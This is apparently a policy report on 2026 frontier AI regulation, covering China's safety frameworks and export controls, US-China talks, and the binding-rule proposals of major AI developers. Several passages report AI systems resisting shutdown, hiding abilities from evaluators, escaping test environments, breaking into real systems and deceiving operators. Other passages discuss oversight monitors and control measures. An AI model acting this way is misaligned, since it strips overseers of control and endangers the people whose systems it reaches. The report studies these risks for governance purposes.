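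The measures regulate services and do not mention model weights. China's leading developers also run chatbots at home, so their main models usually go through registration anyway. But the authorities examine a service with its keyword filters and other safeguards in place, while anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters.

Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their strongest models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company backed by Alibaba, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and called it the largest open-weight system yet built. Independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026).

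### New standards and plans for a law

China's national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to monitoring AI risks, strengthening safety supervision, and supporting research, training data and computing power. It does not add a duty for developers to test their models.

The CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and exerts its influence through TC260's yearly safety frameworks, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains. The 2025 edition recognised that open models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws spread, a remedy that Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying.

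TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, goes much further on loss of control. It describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators, or escape a test environment and break into real systems. It also raises the possibility of AI improving itself faster than people can foresee or control. It acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot update every copy. It still ranks innovation as the first priority.

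The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators could still measure companies against it, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He favoured tightening the requirements as a project's risk rises and relaxing them as it falls, according to the fuller version published by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

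The authorities have also begun to build a safety benchmark for large models, covering concerns such as data leaks and false answers (Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, invites companies to register for its own safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The benchmark and the assessments could eventually supply the capability tests that registration lacks, if regulators make them compulsory.

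A general AI law is further off. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its 2023 and 2024 work plans, and scholars have written their own drafts. In early November 2026 officials described plans for legislation and for safety standards covering development through deployment, but reports of the plans gave no timetable (AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026)). Standards that apply from development onward could cover internal use, which the Interim Measures do not.

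### Export controls and open release

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), companies must already register before transferring or licensing any of them abroad. The ministries took comments on the list until 15 November. The controls do not cover technology that is already public, for instance through open-source release.

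The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that it was not targeting any country. It also promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). An account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

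The registration form records the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the technology's intended use and its price. These details suit a sale to a known customer but reveal little about an open-weight model that anyone can download, and the form does not require safety test results. The proposal also does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Beijing can therefore use the controls to stop an open release, but so far they include no procedure for finding out which releases are dangerous.

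### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models adversarially, protect their data and computers, and study frontier risks. The commitments set no level of danger at which a company must hold back a model. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

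In its paper on the R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that attackers could get dangerous content out of the openly released model and that further training could weaken its built-in protections. Some companies have since become more cautious. In autumn 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and ByteDance had set up a new safety department.

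A staged release gives a developer time to correct problems before publishing the weights. The weights of GLM-5.3 were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models in late 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient protection against misuse for cyberattacks.

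### The United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai

President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN on an international AI institution. It opposes technological monopolies, exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls. TC260's latest framework lists the same complaint among its safety risks, under supply chains.

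China's objection is reasonable. If a group of rich countries set the rules while one of them also restricted the sale of advanced chips, latecomers might never catch up, even if the rules improved safety. Open-weight models also let poorer countries run their own AI without depending on an American supplier. But a test of whether a model can help someone make bioweapons can apply equally to American and Chinese models, so it need not favour any country. The objection is stronger against limits on computing power, or a testing body that only a few countries control, than against testing itself.

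China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, along with an action plan for global governance. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* described the organisation's details as still vague at the time. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement's broad stated aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair.

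The organisation upholds the purposes of the UN Charter but is independent of the UN, even though China prefers UN forums. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. However, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the new body a "natural development" of Xi's initiative. Kazakhstan joined the organisation and two months later signed the Call for Control, which China did not sign, so at least one government sees no conflict between the two.

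### Doubts about Beijing's intentions

Some analysts see the new organisation mainly as a bid for influence. Trivium China (2026) calls it an attempt to compete with the United States and offer developing countries an alternative to Western-led bodies, and points to several abandoned Chinese-led platforms. Xi's promises at the launch centred on development and included 5,000 training places for developing countries. These may be welcome, but they do not provide a way to check whether a new model is safe.

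Open models also bring Chinese companies goodwill, investment and talent, and they undercut the high prices of American rivals (Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). Beijing would have to give up some of these benefits to hold back a dangerous model. It may be preparing to do so in the worst cases, since Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports signs of a system that would treat open models differently according to risk.

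Official bodies have sent mixed signals on loss of control. TC260's 2025 framework made preventing it a principle, but later that year the state-affiliated think tank that tested the coding models ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. TC260's 2026 framework, published after the American break-ins, describes the danger in much more detail. But guidance is easy to write, and the same document puts innovation first.

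China already makes its own companies wait for clearance before public release and has proposed banning some exports outright. These policies are the better evidence that it would accept restraint, but they also serve its older aims of controlling information and valuable technology. Letting foreign inspectors examine an unreleased Chinese model would be a far larger concession than either policy.

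### Talks with the United States

Xi spoke of "good prospects for cooperation" in AI when he met Trump in October 2025, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing it, according to AI Safety in China. AI came up again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two governments launched a dialogue. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* linked the renewed interest to Anthropic's Mythos, which had changed expectations of what frontier models could do. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with giving AI talks a more pragmatic framework. Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

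That visit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two sides did agree to set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, hold its next round in November and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

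The American and Chinese governments' accounts of the AI safety channel nearly match, but they differ on the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which sets the two texts side by side. Within days Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, and in October Beijing protested against American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

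On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the talks a more ambitious agenda, saying they would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). His administration opposes a federal law on the subject, but the two governments could still compare test methods without requiring anyone to use them.

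The incident channel could be useful sooner, because an agent that escapes in one country can reach computers in the other within minutes. A week after Bessent spoke, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Without an agreed threshold, each side can decide for itself whether an embarrassing incident is serious enough to report. By early December, neither appeared to have announced any results from the November talks.

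## Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft: the case for binding rules

The White House opposes binding federal rules partly for the sake of American developers, but several of them have asked for such rules. Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a model before release or even during training. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety tests, Microsoft wants the government to do the testing, and Google DeepMind supports a standards body led by the United States. They agree less on who should make the final decision when a model does badly on a test.

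### Why a company would ask for a law

Competition is a careful developer's most practical reason to support binding rules. If two companies finish similar models in the same week and one spends six more weeks on tests, its rival wins the early customers and the money to train its next model. A law that makes both wait removes that advantage. Amodei argues that even if most companies act safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and it wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

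An agreement among companies to slow down may break antitrust law, because competitors would be jointly holding back a product, and any company could leave the agreement once it became expensive. A statute would solve both problems, at least within one country.

Anthropic also tries to lead by example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which rivals copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore also racing towards superintelligence,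 and that even its best practices are woefully inadequate. Setting an example also has little effect on a company whose investors prefer speed, which is an argument for a law.

The executives also fear losing control of the technology. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman and Brockman warned in November that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". According to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI leaders beg*, many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest in-house models are now too dangerous to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

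Sceptics may regard a company's claim that its product is dangerously powerful as advertising. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that it was a pity nobody could do anything about the pace. Anthropic has at least delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei will not stop altogether, because he thinks authoritarian states would then build the technology first and because he expects great benefits from it.

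Public trust is another reason. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and he rejected the popular industry view that it needs better marketing. A hospital or bank cannot check for itself whether a frontier model is safe, so a credible outside test would help it decide to buy one. The midterm elections also mattered, because a company that thinks a law is coming anyway has good reason to help write it. Two days before the vote, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that they expected AI companies to face harsher treatment from Washington afterwards.

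A national rule would also spare developers a separate set of duties in each state. Critics such as David Sacks suspect that the developers backing binding rules want to impose costs that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot.

### The plans of June and July 2026

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and now chairs it, published his own plan for regulating frontier AI in the summer. So did Altman and Amodei, all within about five weeks. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on a good deal:

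- Independent outsiders should test frontier models before release.
- A single body should set standards, certify that companies meet them, and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous.
- The United States should take the lead, in place of a patchwork of state or rival national rules.
- The rules should cover only the most powerful models and deal first with national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

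The three executives differ from the governments behind the Call for Control in preferring American leadership. A body led from Washington would give Norway or Kenya better information about the models their citizens use, but no vote on what counts as too dangerous.

The plans differed on how much power the American government should hold. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release. The choice between a federal agency and an industry body matters even if everyone accepts the same tests. A government-approved industry body can hire experts quickly and pay them well, but it depends on the companies it judges. A federal agency is more independent of those companies but more exposed to pressure from the president.

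Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new airliner's design before it can carry passengers and can ground the fleet if a fault appears later. His June plan would apply above a compute threshold and require tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring about the other three dangers sooner. The government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

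Amodei would accept testing by either the government or private evaluators that it authorises and inspects. Delegating this work can be risky. In aviation, the FAA left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Aircraft engineers also know roughly how much load a wing must bear, but there is no equally settled standard for how often an AI model may deceive its operators and still be fit for release.

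Amodei had previously wanted less regulation. In 2024 he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because he feared that a law written too early would miss the main dangers and create pointless work. From Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework, he thought requirements of little value could easily take up 95 percent of the effort. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made developers publish information, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Amodei changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. He now thought the risks were definite enough to regulate directly.

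### What OpenAI has asked for since 2023

OpenAI's position has changed more than once:

- **May 2023:** Altman tells a Senate panel that a new agency should license the most capable models.
- **August 2024:** OpenAI opposes SB 1047 and argues that frontier safety is a matter for the federal government.
- **March 2025:** OpenAI asks the Trump administration to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials.
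- **May 2025:** Altman tells senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".
- **September 2026:** OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national rules.

OpenAI's latest request came on 9 September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to act before it adjourned. According to Stanciuc, Lehane wanted common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. Developers would have to monitor their models for misalignment and give prompt written notice when a model got around security controls. A model would also have to pass an alignment evaluation before deployment.

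This last demand amounts to a release gate, which Altman had opposed 16 months earlier. Its strength would depend on who writes the evaluation and grades the model. A gate that developers run themselves would add little to existing practice, while one run by a federal agency would bring OpenAI close to Amodei's plan. Stanciuc describes the request without naming an agency.

OpenAI's own conduct seems inconsistent with the demand for prompt notice, since the company did not email Australia about the Medicare breach until the day after Lehane's request.

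OpenAI wants the rules to depend on a model's capability, while Amodei's June plan starts from a compute threshold. A law could combine the two by requiring tests for models above a compute threshold and basing the next step on their capability.

While it waited for Congress, OpenAI backed the four California bills as part of its "reverse federalism". *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that it was also the company most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's bipartisan talks. But *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) points out that Brockman helps fund a super PAC (a campaign group with no spending limit) that wants federal law to override state AI laws. Brockman's donations are not company policy, but they make it harder for state legislators to trust OpenAI's support for state laws.

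### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said it contained the proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft was weaker in several ways than what Amodei had described that month.

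Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. It would have to persuade the court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

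Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), which reports his objection, also criticises the rules for evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Evaluators would have to report any imminent risk they found to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, but a careless evaluator might not find one.

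The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's new law. Anthropic had never ruled out preemption, but in June it had told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Critics thought the draft fell well short of that standard. Hashim considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let a federal secretary act first and defend the order afterwards.

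Hashim praised the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He thinks the administration's treatment of Anthropic explains much of the draft. A president who dislikes a company could use a broad power over releases to punish it, and a judge is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary, so there is a case for involving a court. But the FRONTIER Act already gives a developer a quick hearing and an appeal, and it doesn't leave a dangerous model in use while lawyers prepare their case.

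*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the criticism left Anthropic on the defensive, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough". Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published principles that reversed the draft on most of the disputed points.

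| | Amodei's plan, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A federal agency, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| Who can block a model | The government | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a set administrative process |
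| What they can block | Deployment | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Level of risk | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| State laws on frontier AI | Remain unless Congress passes a rigorous law | Overridden | Remain, and states can go further in most areas |

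### Amodei's principles of 30 November

Amodei wants any federal law on frontier AI to contain at least five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** A developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or puts one to internal use. It discloses serious incidents and shares sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government can block training, internal use or release.
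3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable new model has to wait before it helps to build the next one.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power over training and internal use is the largest change from his June plan. It would cover models used only internally, like those behind the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. Officials would also learn about projects from risk assessments at the start of training, before having to decide whether to stop one.

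Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company to present only its best results. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Amodei credits the White House Accord with advocating similar steps, but its signatories promise only to hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check their controls.

The waiting period needs more explanation. Amodei fears full recursive self-improvement, where AI designs its successors without people. Suppose a company needs six months to build a model, and each model halves the time required for the next. The second takes three months, the third six weeks, and the whole series, however long, fits into a single year:

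6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

No real company could keep speeding up forever, because experiments take time and chips are limited. But even a few rounds of speedup would leave people very little time to find a flaw in one model before it helped design the next. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to its successor or weaken the tests that should catch it.

VandeHei and Allen put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. A company could then complete only about four to six generations a year, even if development took no time. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, which would allow 26. Its wait is much shorter than the one its chief executive wants the law to require, although a company that alone waited 90 days would fall behind its rivals.

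A company could weaken the limit by building a series of slightly better models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Closing this loophole would require a common measure of capability. The company could also keep using its older models during the wait, so research would continue at the previous pace. That seems acceptable, since Amodei wants to prevent a runaway, not to stop all research.

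Amodei also answers two objections that often come from industry. He thinks the United States can accept some delay if it keeps advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China, blocks Chinese access to data centres and protects its models from theft and copying. Mowshowitz agrees and, without having read them in full, supports the three export-control bills Amodei favours. On lawsuits, Amodei says that complying with a new safety law should not protect a company from liability for harm caused by its carelessness. Anthropic gives something up by taking this position, because protection from lawsuits is one of the main benefits a company could hope for from a federal statute.

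His fifth principle remains the vaguest. A government could limit the pace by capping computing power, spacing out releases or setting a maximum capability for each year, and these measures would affect the companies very differently.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which looks at AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. They write that competition gives people choice and that countries have a growing stake in building the best systems. Both are reasons to go faster. They base their case for limits on the human perspective, which holds that people should keep control of their own future.

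Altman and Brockman propose that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass a threshold, a laboratory would first have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same.

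The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies. As Constantin noted, it also does not specify who would enforce the limits or what would happen to a company that ignored one. It would be an agreement among laboratories, not a law, so as it stands compliance would be voluntary. In September, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory gates. Its November proposal addresses a greater danger but is weaker than those gates, unless the company intends Congress to write the limits into law later.

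OpenAI does suggest a measure, called perplexity, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. If it gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

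A model that gives three successive pieces the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the cube root of 64. Its uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

A developer can calculate perplexity with little computation throughout training, and it tends to improve smoothly, so the developer would have some warning that a threshold is near. An outside body could compare companies' models by testing them all on the same secret text, but it would have to correct for the different ways models divide text into pieces.

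Perplexity has serious gaps as a limit on danger. Later training can teach a model to carry out long tasks or break into computers without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. More time to reason or better tools also let a model do more without changing its score. Perplexity also gives no natural comparison with people, since even fairly small models already predict the next word better than people do. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score does not measure how dangerous a person is.

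The proposal has a better idea for the first threshold, which is to base it on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Evaluators could test that safeguard by planting bad behaviour in a trial and counting how often the monitors noticed it. Someone would still have to set the pass mark, and it is hard to see why the laboratories should set it alone.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

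Google DeepMind has taken a less specific position than Anthropic or OpenAI. On 30 November, Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact to keep people in control of AI and, according to VandeHei and Allen, looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". In September he had also supported the direction of Amodei's first essay on pacing. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists that essay's three steps: outside evaluators within companies, common standards and limits among democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

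Supporting a direction commits Google to very little. Burnham's four principles include outside checks but no mandatory test before release, so Hassabis's July plan remains the clearest statement of what he wants. Google has been more definite about state law, asking the Trump administration in March 2025 to support federal preemption of state rules on frontier models.

Microsoft proposed licences for the most capable models as early as 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said around the start of December that "there is no path forward without regulation". The company's paper *AI Safety Can't Wait*, from the same month, asks for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft builds its own models and sells other developers' models to its business customers, so it has a commercial interest in tests that customers trust. It did not sign the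 White House Accord, and its proposal for government testers goes further than the Accord's use of auditors chosen by the companies.

### The four positions compared

| Company | Who decides | What triggers the rule | Can anyone block a release? | Should federal law override state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The government, with tests by its agencies or licensed organisations | The start of training or internal use of a new frontier model | Yes, and the government could also block training and internal use | Mostly no; federal law should be a minimum |
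| OpenAI | Congress would set the rules of September; laboratories would agree on the limits of November | A model's capability | Yes, through a mandatory alignment test, but it is unclear who would run it | It wants Congress to adopt a baseline built by the states; unclear whether states could exceed it |
| Google DeepMind | A standards body led by the United States | Membership of the small class of most powerful models | The body could restrict access to a model it judged too dangerous | Yes for frontier models, according to Google in 2025 |
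| Microsoft | Government testers | Membership of the class of most advanced models | Testing must come first; unclear what follows a bad result | Unclear |

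## Developers and advisers who oppose new binding rules or want them narrow

The heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord, but they have asked for far fewer legal requirements than Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft have. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg trusts competition and lawsuits to keep developers careful. Nvidia's Jensen Huang would regulate the products that companies build with AI, and SpaceX's Elon Musk wants rival labs to check each other's models.

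### Zuckerberg and the incentives of each laboratory

Three days after Amodei called for companies to slow down together, Zuckerberg answered that competition and liability already gave each company enough reason to act on its own, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). He accepted that a company may have to slow down, and said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

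Zuckerberg also wants laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Amodei shares his worry about that race but, unlike Zuckerberg, thinks the law should limit its speed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places Zuckerberg closer to Huang on the pace of AI development.

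Zuckerberg's broader argument, in *The Future is for Everyone*, is that a balance of power is "the foundation of safety". He distrusts the idea that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a few institutions to control. A balance of power is a good safeguard against one company or government dominating the rest, but it works poorly where attack is easier than defence, because millions of people with capable AI agents could not undo one person's release of a pathogen. Wide access also does not require open weights. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power, which sounds like a service run on Meta's own computers.

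Market pressure works best when the people at risk are customers. Hugging Face and the Australian health service could not have punished OpenAI for the 2026 break-ins by choosing another chatbot. Victims like these can sue, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so an accident that killed a million people might cost its shareholders no more than one just large enough to bankrupt the company.

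More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zuckerberg's own company, Meta, signed a letter in July asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

### Huang and the regulation of products

Huang argued at King Charles's AI meeting in Scotland on 17 September that lawmakers should regulate products, such as social media, and that AI is a technology, not a product. Health care and transport already have their own rules, and lawmakers could add to them "whenever new laws are needed", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Regulate the products*. That is less absolute than the position in Ingham (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, published a day earlier.

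He does want companies to test their products strictly in sealed laboratories and delay any that are unsafe. He compared an unfinished AI product to a car or an aircraft engine that is not ready for release. The comparison is awkward for him because cars have to meet legal safety standards and Amodei modelled his own plan for government approval on aviation.

Huang sounded more cautious in August, when he said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. In September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). He wanted development to go "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026), but said speed was no reason to release unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*).

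Huang told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that if laboratories had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He doubts that this is the case, since a company can always decide not to launch, and he thinks existing laws are enough, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). But it is unclear which existing law would let an American official close a laboratory before it had done serious damage. The FRONTIER Act would at least allow an emergency order against a model, so the scenario Huang describes is a reason to pass the kind of law he considers unnecessary.

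Nvidia also has a commercial interest in how the rules work. Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, while a limit on capability would not. Amodei raised both options in September and now prefers capability thresholds, which should make his plan somewhat easier for Nvidia to accept.

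Nvidia is already subject to binding rules on chip exports. On 3 December its CEO, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing about the smuggling of its chips into China. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott was speaking about chips, but supporters of model rules could ask the same about frontier developers.

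### Musk and review by rival laboratories

Musk wants AI companies to examine each other's most advanced models before release. In July he suggested that the leading developers hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, with government intervention as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

Rival laboratories have the skills and computing power that most governments lack, but they also have a reason to delay a competitor's launch, or to review its model leniently and expect the same treatment. Publishing the reviews would help with both problems, but companies would want to keep trade secrets out of them.

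Competition law is another obstacle to Musk's plan. TechSpot reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust suit over an agreement to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving. Letting companies delay each other's products would invite more such suits. The plan might therefore need Congress to protect the reviewers from them, even if no government official examined a model.

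In September Musk complained that European rules greatly delay AI development (Knudsen, 2026, *Musk kritiserer Europas KI-reguleringer*). A week later he backed the direction of Amodei's first essay on pacing. Yang (2026), in *Elon Musk's AI safety push clashes with regulation*, saw a conflict between these positions, though someone can want companies to slow down by agreement and still distrust regulators. Musk does not oppose every law. In 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one the state later enacted. xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU's Code, and it sued over the Colorado law, which dealt with discrimination. He seems to object less to rules about catastrophic risk than to rules on other subjects.

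### Release gates and open weights

Developers of open-weight models also object that requiring approval before release could prevent them from publishing weights at all. Suppose a regulator approves a model only if its developer can show that a novice could not use it to make a pathogen. A company that runs the model as a service can cite its filters, its monitoring of users and its power to close accounts. A developer loses control of these safeguards once it publishes the weights, so the same model might be approved as a service but rejected as a download.

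An early version of California's SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely, which would have ruled out publishing its weights. Legislators later limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control.

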